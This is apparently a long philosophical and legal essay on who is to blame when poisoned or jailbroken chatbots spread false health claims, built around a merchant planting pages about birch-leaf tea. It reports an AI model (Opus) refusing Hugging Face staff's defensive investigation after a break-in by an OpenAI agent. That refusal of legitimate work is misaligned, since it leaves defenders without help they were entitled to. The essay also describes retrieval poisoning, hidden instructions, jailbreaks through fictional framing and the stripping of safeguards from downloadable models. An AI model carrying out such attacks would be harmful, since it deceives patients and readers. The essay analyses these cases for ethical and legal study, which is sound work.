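Korsgaard shows that lying to a murderer at your door can pass this test. Suppose he hides his purpose and asks whether your friend is at home. Your lie would work even if everyone in your position lied, because the murderer assumes you don't know that you are in that position. By deceiving you, he has given up his protection against being deceived. The lie still fails the test of possible assent. Korsgaard concludes that, because we have to deal with evil, morality sometimes permits, or even requires, something that is wrong from an ideal point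 of view.

A developer might use this to defend a chatbot that gives would-be poisoners useless instructions instead of refusing. The defence is somewhat persuasive if the user has lied about being a chemist. But the developer often can't tell who is lying, and some of the false instructions would go to real chemists, who have deceived nobody and might get hurt. Refusing is safer, and it doesn't mislead anyone about what the chatbot will do.

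### Who lies when a poisoned model answers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is telling another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. A lie doesn't have to succeed or even be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He has lied even though the comrade turns out to be there.

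A poisoned model that recommends the tea is not lying. It can't state what it believes to be false if it has no beliefs, and if it has something like beliefs, the planted text has probably shaped them, so the answer is sincere but mistaken. A chatbot with hidden instructions to give wrong health advice is more plausibly lying, because it may well represent the right answer while giving another one. But lying also requires intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have any.

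It is easier to show that the merchant lied. People can lie to a general audience, as in a magazine advertisement, and through a machine, as when someone types false answers into a bank's cash machine. So when a chatbot repeats the merchant's sentence to a patient, the merchant has lied to the patient through the chatbot.

But chatbots rarely just repeat sentences. Suppose the merchant's hidden line is only "recommend birch-leaf tea", and the model adds on its own that the tea is safe for people with kidney disease. The patient now believes something false and dangerous, but strictly speaking nobody lied about it. The merchant's line isn't a lie by the standard definition, because it is a command rather than a statement and addresses a program rather than a person. The merchant also never said anything about kidneys.

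"Deception" is the better word here, because the merchant set out to give patients false beliefs about the tea and chose a tool that makes up its own arguments. It would be odd if this were more excusable than lying. *Lying, Deception and Kant* makes a similar point about people who plant false physical evidence of where they are. Planting the evidence manipulates the person who finds it and fails to respect their rationality, just as lying would, so a Kantian has to condemn both on the same grounds.

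### Bullshit and indifference to truth

People can spread falsehoods without lying if they don't care whether what they say is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech made with this indifference "bullshit". Fisher (2024) lists four conditions in Frankfurt's account. The bullshitter is indifferent to the truth of what they say, is indifferent to what the audience believes, wants the audience to think they are not bullshitting, and is not lying. Fisher's example is a visiting politician who says that the people make this town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise".

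Influence operations probably employ both liars and bullshitters. A propagandist who reports that a village has fallen, knowing that it has not, is lying. An employee who has to edit a hundred articles a month for an imitation encyclopaedia may neither know nor care which of them are true. Frankfurt considered bullshit the greater enemy of truth because liars at least pay attention to the truth, but the distinction makes little difference to a reader of the encyclopaedia.

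In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to chatbots in the article "ChatGPT is bullshit". They objected to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model tries to perceive the world and occasionally fails, whereas its designers built it to produce convincing text. They distinguished hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which doesn't. In their view ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because a program that can't care about anything can't care about truth.

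Fisher doubts that this follows, because indifference may be a state of mind, which a mindless program can't have. And a program without intentions may not say anything, just as the wind doesn't say "shhh" when it blows through trees. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* likewise objects to applying Frankfurt's concept to something that isn't an agent.

Fisher therefore suggests a definition that doesn't require a mind. A model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. By this definition, a model can stop bullshitting. In October 2023, ChatGPT answered a question from Fisher with a detailed story about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond. When asked the same question a month later, it replied that it knew of no such incident.

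David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan have criticised Hicks, Humphries and Slater for focusing on the speaker instead of the output. In *Output first*, Wyatt illustrates this criticism with two cases. ChatGPT lists five academic articles that don't exist, and Claude writes a report identifying real flaws in a draft paper. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would have to call both answers bullshit, but only the list is. Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't advance any of the inquiry's aims.

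These accounts differ on whether a poisoned answer is bullshit. If everything a chatbot writes is bullshit, calling the recommendation of birch-leaf tea bullshit doesn't explain what is wrong with it in particular. On Fisher's definition, a model that searches carefully, finds only the merchant's pages and accepts their claim has not bullshitted, because it did assess the claim, though with evidence the merchant had corrupted. On Wyatt's definition, the recommendation is bullshit because it doesn't help the patient find out how to control their blood pressure. But a careful doctor's honest mistake would also be bullshit if it helped the patient no more than the chatbot did, which seems unfair to the doctor.

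Fisher's question is more useful to a developer, who needs to know whether the model failed to check a claim or checked it against bad sources. But neither account identifies the wrongdoer, so we still have to ask who meant to mislead the patient or didn't care whether they did.

### Manipulation and the conspiracy theorist

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who work on the ethics of information technology, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. They distinguish it from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which leaves people no acceptable alternative. The definition doesn't require falsehood, so true statements can also be manipulative.

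A chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories is a good test of the distinction between persuasion and manipulation. Suppose someone believes that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. A chatbot says it will argue against this, then gives a dozen accurate reasons. The persuasion experiments suggest that the believer may give up because they can't check twelve claims at once, and may not notice that this is why. The chatbot's aim is open, but the way it works is partly hidden and takes advantage of the limits of human attention.

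Influencing people in ways they do not notice is not always manipulation, since a good teacher does this by choosing vivid examples. A more reasonable test seems to be whether the believer would still have grounds for their new belief after finding out how the chatbot had persuaded them. They would, because they could check the twelve reasons and find them accurate. If a chatbot had instead talked someone into the theory with invented evidence, that person would have no grounds for believing it once they found out.

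Now suppose the chatbot gives the same accurate reasons while posing as a fellow believer who has started to have doubts. This is manipulation, because it hides its purpose and exploits the trust that believers place in one another. A consequentialist may accept it because the person ends up closer to the truth. But it is hard to argue that the disguise is necessary, since openly persuasive chatbots also changed many voters' views.

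Outsider attacks are clearly hidden, but it is less clear what weakness they exploit. It is sensible for a patient to trust a chatbot that is nearly always right, so "weakness" has to include reasonable dependence on others if retrieval poisoning is to count as manipulation of the patient. The requirement of secrecy may also be too strict. A chatbot could openly tell anxious parents that they will be to blame if they vaccinate their child and the child falls ill. Many people would call this manipulative, even though neither the aim nor the method is hidden.

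### Wrongs done to people as knowers

Deception and manipulation wrong the person who receives the output. An attack can also wrong the people the output describes, by making others less likely to believe them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs that concern people's knowledge and understanding. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) describes the two kinds she distinguished. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice about someone's identity leads others to give their word too little credit. The paper's example is Flint, Michigan, where officials repeatedly dismissed residents who said their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage. The water contained dangerous levels of lead. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts people need to understand or explain their own experience,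 as many transgender people have found.

Kay and colleagues extend the idea to generative AI in four ways. A model can amplify testimonial injustice by repeating prejudices from its training data. People can also cause this injustice deliberately, by prompting or jailbreaking a model into discrediting a person or group. Kay and colleagues call this manipulative testimonial injustice. A model can misrepresent a culture because it doesn't understand it, as when an image generator gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors broad American smiles. And a model can give some groups worse access to information than others.

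Deliberate attacks are mainly manipulation rather than amplification, but the boundary is blurred. In NewsGuard's tests from early 2023, ChatGPT repeated the lie that parents bereaved by the Parkland school shooting were paid actors. Kay and colleagues treat this as amplification, because the model had learned the lie from its training data. But it repeated the lie because the testers asked it to, which looks more like manipulation. An attack will often involve both, since an attacker who wants to discredit a group can draw on prejudice the model has already learned.

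The parents are wronged even if they never see the text and no reader does them any material harm, because people stop believing them about the deaths of their own children. The case fits Fricker's account imperfectly because, according to Kay and colleagues, conspiracy theorists smeared the parents for supporting gun control, not out of prejudice about who they were. Their example of ChatGPT agreeing to write propaganda denying the abuse of Uyghurs in Chinese internment camps fits better, because such propaganda discredits members of an ethnic minority who have described the abuse.

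The patient who reads about birch-leaf tea has suffered no testimonial injustice at all. The merchant lied to them, but nobody doubted their word.

### People with few reliable sources

Access to information matters most for people whose language or country has little reliable coverage. Kay and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5 answered questions about airstrikes. When asked in Turkish about a strike on alleged Kurdish militants, it gave lower average death tolls than when asked in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. It also gave lower tolls for Israeli strikes in Hebrew than in Arabic, and in one case was more likely to deny in Hebrew that a strike had happened. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the problem persists. In 2026 CivilNet found chatbots repeating falsehoods about Armenian politics, and Russian speakers in Latvia got far more links to hostile state sources than Latvian speakers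 did.

One could call this bad luck, since small languages have fewer newspapers for models to learn from, and that can happen without anyone being prejudiced. Kay and colleagues reply that developers have given these languages a low priority. This is a fair point about testing and safeguards, which a company can choose to pay for. It explains the lack of journalism less well, since a chatbot company didn't cause that and can't easily fix it.

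This is also probably not hermeneutical injustice in Fricker's sense. An Armenian voter who gets a false answer about the prime minister has the concepts to understand politics but lacks the accurate information that an English speaker would have got about a British politician. This looks more like an unfair share of a public good, such as clean water or schooling, which can still be a serious injustice.

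An attacker who picks a language because its speakers are poorly protected makes the unfairness worse and benefits from it. Suppose the merchant advertises the tea in English and Armenian, and only the Armenian pages get past the chatbot's safeguards. The Armenian patients can complain that the merchant deceived them and that the developer left them more exposed than others. If the merchant goes out of business, only the complaint against the developer remains.

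Crude defences against these attacks can also be unjust. For example, developers who set a chatbot to treat every Russian-language page as unreliable would discredit honest journalists for writing in Russian.

### Five principles for writing prompts

Judging an attack can also mean judging what kind of person would carry it out. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, come close to this approach by describing the attitudes and habits of a responsible user. They propose five principles:

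1. Epistemic humility: write prompts that leave room for your own assumptions to be wrong.
2. Openness about uncertainty: ask the model to separate established findings from speculation, and to say where the evidence supports more than one conclusion.
3. Attention to sources: ask what a claim rests on, and check the originals.
4. No deceptive framing: don't use roles or stories to create false authority or to steer the model towards manipulative content.
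5. Awareness of limits: give the model tasks that suit it, and leave fact-checking and important decisions to people.

For example, a user should ask for the range of views on climate-related restrictions on movement, rather than for the evidence that "climate lockdowns" are necessary and inevitable. The user should also ask the chatbot to clearly separate claims based on evidence from those based on political or ethical assumptions.

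Germani and Spitale argue that prompts like this are more effective as well as more ethical, but only for people who want to learn, evaluate or communicate something accurately. They accept that a prompt designed to manipulate can be highly effective for the person who wrote it. The promise of better answers therefore can't persuade the merchant, because a balanced summary of the evidence on birch-leaf tea would work against the merchant's purpose.

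The ban on deceptive framing covers the merchant. Germani and Spitale give jailbreaking for disinformation as an example, and mention evidence that even polite wording can make models more likely to produce it. The merchant therefore violates the principles, but they provide no reason for the merchant to care. This weakness isn't special to them, since few deceivers would be moved by Kant either. But the principles also don't explain why deceptive framing is wrong, which requires something like the argument about assent. They call for "particular caution" with methods that get round safeguards, which leaves room for the teacher who wants a misleading article for a lesson.

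The principles are more useful for someone who half-believes in the tea, asks a model to "demonstrate" that it works, and then posts the result as an objective review. Germani and Spitale call this epistemic deception, whether or not the person consciously intends it. By the standard definition it isn't a lie, because the person believes the conclusion, but they have misled readers about how they reached it. Starting with an open question might have prevented this.

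Patients can follow the principles too. Asking who publishes the claims about the tea might expose the merchant, but asking for the best evidence on both sides might not if the merchant wrote all of it. A patient who asks careless questions could have been more careful, but this doesn't reduce the wrong the merchant did to them.

### A true claim planted in secret

Suppose a nurse discovers the merchant's pages and uses the same tactic against them. The nurse sets up twenty websites under the names of invented doctors, all warning patients not to replace their tablets with birch-leaf tea. All the claims about the tea on these sites are true. A chatbot finds the sites and passes on the warning, and a patient who was about to stop taking the tablets keeps taking them.

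In a second case, a man jailbreaks a chatbot into writing a false article about vaccines. He deletes it without reading it, and nobody else sees it.

| Way of judging | The nurse's warning | The deleted article |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Good, unless exposure would damage trust in real warnings | Not wrong, apart from a slight risk of a leak |
| Possible assent | Wrong, because patients don't know who is advising them | Wrongs no reader |
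| Hidden influence | Manipulative, if reasonable trust counts as a weakness | Nobody to manipulate |
| Epistemic injustice | None | None, since nobody loses credibility |
| Principles for prompting | Creates false authority, though not through a prompt | Depends on why he wanted it |

The sharpest disagreement is over the nurse. Korsgaard's *What's Wrong With Lying?* takes as its test case a lie told for someone's own good. Consequentialists usually oppose such lies because they think people are the best judges of what is good for them. Korsgaard replies that if there are facts about what is good for people, there should also be experts on those facts, who would then be allowed to lie. The nurse is such an expert, and knows better than the patient what the tea will do. On the Kantian view, this expertise doesn't settle whether the nurse may lie, because patients have a right to make their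 own decisions about their lives, whether or not they are good at it.

The nurse can't appeal to the exception for deceiving a deceiver, because the merchant is the deceiver and the nurse's fake doctors deceive the patient. The truth of the warning doesn't help either, because the nurse has lied about who wrote it. If the nurse had hidden an instruction to chatbots in an honest page, the nurse wouldn't have lied to any person, but patients still wouldn't know why their chatbot had mentioned the tea.

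The nurse could first try publishing the warning under their own name, which would wrong nobody and might work just as well in a data void. If chatbots didn't use the honest page and patients were dying, the deception would be easier to defend. Even then, the nurse would probably owe patients an explanation afterwards. Korsgaard notes that consequentialists have trouble making sense of this, because if a lie was right because of its effects, there is nothing to apologise for. Intuitionists, who think we can simply see that lying is wrong, find it easier to explain. They hold that a justified lie still breaks a real duty, even though a more important duty outweighs it.

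### A falsehood nobody reads

There is much less disagreement about the deleted article. It would count as a successful jailbreak in a safety test, but it is hard to find a victim. The man hasn't lied to readers, because a lie has to be told to someone. At most he wronged the company slightly, if he lied to get the article. The article isn't even bullshit on Fisher's or Wyatt's definition, since he wasn't asking a factual question and nobody offered the text as a contribution to an inquiry.

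Only his reason for doing it is left to judge. If he was curious whether the safeguard would hold, there is little to criticise. If he meant to publish the article and lost his nerve, his plan was bad, though he deserves some credit for dropping it.

If he instead publishes the article and by chance nobody ever visits the page, a consequentialist who judges by expected effects will still blame him. His method also fails the Kantian test of whether everyone could use it, since false articles deceive people only as long as most articles are honest. But the Kantian argument from assent applies only when there is someone who could have assented, and here there is no reader. So if publishing the article was wrong, the reason can't be that it wronged a particular reader.

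## Who is responsible for what an attacked model says

Suppose a patient believes the merchant's page, stops taking blood pressure tablets and has a stroke. The merchant is the obvious person to blame, but may be abroad, bankrupt or impossible to identify, while the company that runs the chatbot is easy to find. The patient's family will probably ask why the company didn't prevent this.

### The developer's defence

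The company can reply that somebody else chose to do the damage. As an argument, the reply runs like this:

1. The attacker freely and knowingly chose to cause the harm.
2. Someone who makes such a choice takes over responsibility from everyone who acted earlier.
3. The developer only acted earlier, by making the model.
4. So the developer is not responsible for the harm.

English and American criminal law contains a similar idea. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams on who can take over responsibility in this way. The person must be old enough, of sound mind, fully aware of what they are doing, and free from pressure the first person caused.

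The merchant meets these conditions, but not everyone who gets past a safeguard does. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's response that Raine broke the terms of use and intentionally worked around the safety filters. Its lawyers say that ChatGPT pointed him to sources of support more than 100 times. The family accuses OpenAI of releasing the model despite concerns about its flattery and safety. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the supposed attacker is also the victim, and a teenager in despair is hardly the clear-headed wrongdoer that the defence depends on.

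### Whether a free choice ends earlier responsibility

The philosopher Alan Gewirth defended something close to the second premise in 1981. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) explains his example, in which terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse, and that the terrorists alone would be responsible for the deaths in the city. He appeals to a "principle of the intervening action". Under this principle, a person is not morally responsible for harm that their act leads to only through a second person's act, if the second person knows the circumstances and causes the harm intentionally or recklessly.

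This sounds right for Abrams, but perhaps only because the alternative was so terrible. Pomona College objects that the principle applies to every kind of action, including those that violate nobody's rights. Suppose the terrorists had demanded only Abrams's bicycle. If he kept it and the city burned, people would blame him too, though far less than the terrorists. Adding a safeguard burdens a developer, but it is much more like giving up a bicycle than torturing anyone.

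Blomberg attacks the principle more directly. He imagines an informer who wants a rival dead and knows that the rival murdered another man's beloved. The informer tells that man the truth, 80% confident that he will take revenge, and the man kills the rival. Blomberg argues that the informer is as blameworthy for the killing as if he had shot at the rival with the same chance of killing him, and that the killer is fully to blame too. He rejects what he calls the "pie model", on which the amount of blame is fixed, so more for one person means less for another.

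Unlike the informer, the developer doesn't want anyone to be hurt. Blomberg thinks people can also be responsible for another's free wrongdoing through recklessness or negligence, though they are then less than fully blameworthy. He doesn't discuss people who merely fail to prevent it. So his argument shows that the merchant's guilt doesn't automatically clear the developer. To show that the developer is guilty of anything, we also need to identify a duty it neglected.

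### A locksmith, a gun seller and a newspaper

Who is responsible for what a jailbroken chatbot says depends partly on how easy it was to jailbreak. A locksmith who opens a front door for a burglar claiming to have lost his keys is in a similar position. If the burglar showed a well-forged driving licence with the right address, most people would blame only him. If the locksmith asked for no proof, they would blame the locksmith too, although the burglar chose just as freely. In the same way, a developer shares the blame if one extra sentence about a fictional character is enough to jailbreak its chatbot.

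A gun seller has to take more care than a locksmith because a gun can kill, and more care still if the customer has just threatened somebody. Comparing chatbot developers to gun sellers is harsh, since chatbots mostly produce harmless text, but it also understates how much control some developers have. A seller loses control of the gun at the sale, whereas a developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers takes part in every answer, so it can't claim that its role ended before the chatbot answered.

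A planted page is best compared to a forged letter in a newspaper. Suppose the merchant forges a letter from a local doctor praising birch-leaf tea, and an editor prints it. The merchant has deceived the editor as well as the readers. But the editor acted after the merchant, so the merchant's free choice did not come between the printing and the harm, and even Gewirth's principle can't excuse the editor. A chatbot company that passes on a planted claim is in the same position, except that it can't telephone the author of every web page, as an editor might telephone the doctor. The chatbot can still name the tea company as its source, just as newspapers print letters under the writer's name so that readers know whose opinion they are getting.

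Another person's free choice does not cancel the duty to guard against it in any of these cases. The duty exists because people make such choices. A locksmith, for example, needs to check identities because there are burglars.

### Knowledge and control

Blame usually requires that a person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and had some control over it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper about military AI, distinguishes recklessness, which is foreseeing harm and doing nothing to prevent it, from negligence, which is failing to consider that harm is probable.

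*Acting with AI* (2026) points out that a developer can't predict which hallucination a model will produce in response to a new question, which makes it hard to prove that a particular injury was foreseeable. Some scholars reply that courts can instead ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Anyone at a chatbot company could have predicted that some seller would plant false health claims, even if no one there could have predicted a lie about birch-leaf tea.

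This reply can be taken too far, since any harm is foreseeable if we describe it vaguely enough. A reasonable compromise might be to ask whether the description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. "Somebody will misuse this" is too vague, but "Sellers will plant pages about obscure remedies" suggests that a chatbot should say who published a claim.

In another lawsuit against OpenAI, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. If it could not have known, that is a good answer to the complaint that it should have warned someone about him. It is a weaker answer to a complaint about missing safeguards, because a company only has to know that some of its users will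 be dangerous to see the need for safeguards.

Published tests also change what a company knows. A company whose chatbot writes false cancer cures may at first be merely negligent, but if it reads the test results and changes nothing, it is reckless. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares developers with the tug operator in a well-known American case, whose tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. The article says the developer's position is arguably worse, because the tug operator failed to equip its tugs to receive warnings, while the developer has the warnings and ignores them.

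Developers can partly control what an attacked model says, for example by adding a filter, but none can yet make a model that resists every attack. Whether a developer is to blame for a particular answer therefore depends on whether a reasonable precaution would have stopped the attack.

### Many hands

Many people contribute to one false answer about tea. The merchant writes the page, a company hosts it, and engineers at a search firm design the ranking that puts it first. At the chatbot company, one team connects the model to the search engine, another trains it to refuse, and a manager decides that it refuses too often. A clinic then puts the chatbot on its website. Everyone except the merchant can truthfully say they did a small part of the work and knew little about the rest.

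The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes it as the problem of allocating responsibility to individual members of a group that is clearly responsible. Helen Nissenbaum identified it as one of four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers, along with treating errors as unavoidable bugs, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) applies all four to machine learning. A company that calls a planted falsehood a "hallucination" may be both treating the error as an unavoidable bug and blaming the computer. The word makes the error sound like something that just happens to models, so nobody looks for the page it came from or asks who let it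 in.

Australian law has a partial solution when responsibility is spread among people in one company. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a doctrine called "systems intentionality", under which courts can infer a corporation's state of mind from its policies and practices. If a company tests its chatbot only with direct requests and rewards staff for reducing refusals, a court might find the company reckless even though no employee was. But the doctrine doesn't help divide responsibility among the chatbot company, the search firm and the clinic.

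### Floridi's distributed responsibility

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed a more radical answer for cases in which many small, morally neutral actions together produce something morally bad. As Happe and colleagues explain, his theory of distributed moral responsibility holds everyone who was causally relevant to the outcome fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, though good reasons can override this. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) quotes Floridi's name for this, "faultless responsibility", and explains that he wants ethics to pay more attention to the people affected and less to the people acting. Companies could then no longer respond to the patient by blaming one another.

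Happe and colleagues, writing about AI agents for hacking, object that toolmakers may lack both foresight and control. They imagine a toolmaker who builds the best available safeguards into an agent. A user later replaces the agent's language model with a more capable one, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. The toolmaker contributed to what follows, but blaming it would mean holding it accountable for a problem it couldn't have known about or prevented when it built the agent.

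Floridi partly answers the objection, because he asks who is causally accountable for an outcome rather than who deserves punishment. A driver who hits a child without being at fault should still stop and help. Similarly, a developer might owe the patient a correction, or even compensation, without deserving blame. The objection is also weaker against a company that runs its own chatbot, since the company decides when to change the model and can respond to new attacks.

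The default also includes too many people. The patient who asked the question was causally relevant, and so was the journalist whose accurate article on hypertension the chatbot mixed with the merchant's claims. Floridi would presumably excuse them because they couldn't have known better, but this brings back the conditions of knowledge and control that the theory was supposed to do without. *Attributing Responsibility in AI-Induced Incidents* (2024) adds that nobody has worked out how to apply distributed responsibility in practice. The idea seems most useful as a starting point, from which each company has to explain why it should be excused.

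### Dividing responsibility by influence

Germani and Spitale also say responsibility is distributed, but they give each group different duties. Developers choose the training data and safety measures, so they must build models that resist manipulation and give accurate information about their limits. Institutions that deploy the models must provide staff training, policies and checks. Users are responsible for their prompts. Societies decide, through laws and public debate, which uses are acceptable. Germani and Spitale stress that this doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility or make everyone equally responsible.

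The scheme fits the clinic's case well. The clinic didn't build the chatbot and can't retrain it, but chose to put it in front of patients and could have checked what it says about stopping medication. If the clinic didn't check, the developer's failure doesn't excuse that.

The scheme works less well for attacks by outsiders, because it covers only developers, institutions, users and societies. It leaves out the merchant who plants a page, who did the most to cause the harm, as well as web hosts and search companies. The gap is understandable, since Germani and Spitale are writing about prompts. The scheme also gives "societies" a duty that no one in particular has to carry out, which is the problem of many hands again.

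### If some companies can refuse

Companies sometimes suggest that false output is unavoidable. The tests of six chatbots make this hard to believe for at least one kind of output, since ChatGPT and Claude refused every request for false health claims while the other four complied with most of them. The argument from feasibility goes as follows:

1. Some companies reliably refuse these requests.
2. The other companies could do the same at a reasonable cost.
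3. A company that can prevent serious harm at a reasonable cost ought to do so.
4. So the other companies ought to refuse these requests.

The tests directly support only the first premise, and only for notorious claims that were each requested once. A company can't say it was impossible to prevent a failure on sunscreen and cancer, though perhaps it still can for a failure on the tea.

All six chatbots were for the general public, so their companies can't defend the answers by pointing to a special purpose. A chatbot for novelists could use that defense, because it should write villains, including persuasive quacks. A company that advertises fewer restrictions chose to offer them, so it can't cite them as something beyond its control. Publishing a model's parameters isn't much of a defense either. Meta has published the parameters of its Llama models, but the chatbot that failed the test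 was Meta's own service, to which Meta could have added any filter.

A better objection is that safeguards cost money. Strict safeguards may also block useful answers, though the tests didn't measure whether they do. A small company may not be able to afford a large safety team, but Microsoft and Google can, and Microsoft's Copilot was already using a model closely related to ChatGPT's.

Under a legal formula that Krook notes is debated, a company is negligent if it fails to prevent a harm when P × L > B, where P is the probability of the harm, L is its size and B is the burden of preventing it. The earlier calculation for a billion users, with its invented rates, gave 196 strokes a year for one chatbot. Suppose that naming the source of every health claim would prevent half of them, and that each stroke counts as a loss of $100,000. The expected loss prevented is then 98 × $100,000, or $9.8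 million a year. If the burden is $2 million a year, including the inconvenience to users, the company is negligent not to adopt the measure. That would hold even if the estimate of strokes were nearly five times too high, but the estimate rests on so many guesses that it could easily be that wrong.

Krook expects developers to argue that AI's benefits outweigh even large risks. He replies that it is suspicious to be confident about future benefits while claiming that harms are impossible to predict. The comparison is also wrong, because a benefit counts against a safeguard only if the safeguard would prevent it. Labelling the source of a claim about tea would not prevent a cure for cancer.

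The Raine family complains that OpenAI had technology to block users who wanted copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This compares OpenAI with itself, which removes most differences in purpose and budget. The two tasks still differ, because software can compare a copied song with the original, while someone who mentions self-harm may badly need the conversation to continue. The comparison is therefore good evidence that OpenAI could have intervened, but weaker evidence that it should have cut off the conversation.

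A company isn't excused because its competitors are equally lax. In the tugboat case, most operators had not yet adopted radios, and the court held that a whole industry can lag behind what care requires. English law is slightly more lenient toward professionals, who aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. But Krook points out that the practice must also stand up to logical scrutiny, and it would be hard to justify a chatbot refusing to write a false cancer cure on request but then writing it for a fictional doctor.

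### Models that anyone can download

When a developer has published a model's parameters, it is true that the developer acted only before the attack. It can no longer see what people ask, install a new filter or recall the copies. Happe and colleagues note that people can also remove the safeguards.

This loss of control doesn't excuse the developer, because the developer chose it knowing what would follow. It does change when we should judge the developer. A company that runs a chatbot has duties for as long as it runs it, but most of an open developer's duties fall before release. Since the developer knows that somebody will remove the safeguards, it should test the model without them and decide whether that version is safe enough to publish. It can also leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder for a user to reverse than a refusal.

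How strict this test should be depends on how much harm releasing the model would add. A stripped model will write the merchant's article, but dozens of models that people have already downloaded will too, so withholding one more would protect few patients. Instructions for a biological weapon call for a stricter test, because a more capable model might give help that no earlier one could.

Withholding models also harms people. Happe and colleagues report that after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate. Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the staff had to use a downloadable model instead. If only a few companies control the capable models, those companies also decide who can use them to defend against attacks.

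Other people take on responsibility after the release. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and shares the result does so knowingly. A business that puts a downloaded model on its website gains the control that the original developer gave up, and should have the same duties as any other company that runs a chatbot.

### Negligence after a jailbreak

Courts have to decide who pays. To win a negligence case in Britain, a victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused them a loss by breaching it. A developer could argue that the user's jailbreak was a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that breaks the chain of causation.

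Krook would allow this defence only if the developer identified the user, proved that a jailbreak took place, and perhaps also showed that its safeguards had been sufficient. He thinks it would be unconscionable to let a company keep weak safeguards and then rely on the ease of breaking them, so he would limit the defence to sophisticated attacks. Sophistication could be measured by the cost of finding a jailbreak, which FAR.AI has estimated. A jailbreak that an attacker can find for $24 is presumably not sophisticated, but one that costs more than $14,000 might be.

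Requiring the company to identify the user seems too strict, since a careful company could lose its defence merely because the merchant used a VPN. The requirement does at least protect victims, who would otherwise have nobody to sue. It might be better if the defence depended only on whether the safeguards were adequate, and the company were left to look for the merchant.

Krook also considers making jailbreaking a crime. He recognises that this could burden researchers, and favours an offence for people who knowingly bypass safeguards. But the satirist who explains a joke to get past a refusal also bypasses them knowingly. If the offence required an intention to harm somebody, it would still apply to the merchant but not to the satirist.

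For risks to society as a whole, Krook proposes strict liability, which means the developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The law already treats some chemical pollution this way. Strict liability is the nearest legal equivalent to Floridi's faultless responsibility and has the same weakness. As Krook admits, researchers have worked on adversarial attacks for more than twenty years without eliminating jailbreaks, so developers would be paying for something they don't yet know how to prevent.

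*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes instead to protect developers from private lawsuits over their users' misuse, as an incentive to join a system of private oversight. The protection would not cover breaches of statutes such as consumer protection laws. American gun makers have a similar immunity, with exceptions. But the patient never agreed to this arrangement and would lose the chance of compensation. The paper also suggests a milder version, in which courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That would be fairer, provided victims could see the company's test results, which are usually the only proof.

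Courts will have many chances to choose between these positions. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The widow in the Florida case has had to argue that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

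### Defamation by chatbots

Defamation law starts from who published a statement, so a newspaper that repeats a libel can generally be liable along with the person who first made it. The Munich court took a similar approach when it treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own words, which leaves little room for the problem of many hands. Nobody had attacked Google in that case, but the same reasoning would probably apply if an AI Overview repeated an accusation that the merchant had planted against a rival. Google could then try to recover its losses from the merchant.

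American law is less settled. A federal statute protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. If a chatbot quotes the merchant's page word for word, the company may argue that the words belong to the merchant. That is much harder to argue when the model writes its own sentence and adds a detail not on the page.

The user can also be liable. Krook gives the example of someone who tells an AI agent to send an email. Writing the text and sending it are foreseeable steps in that task, so if the email is defamatory, the user might be responsible for it.

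### Harmful manipulation in EU law

Lawsuits usually come after harm has occurred, but the EU's AI Act also lets regulators act beforehand. It bans some systems, including those that manipulate people's behaviour in ways that cause physical or psychological harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, and reduce any "systemic risks". Publishing a model's parameters doesn't exempt a developer from these duties.

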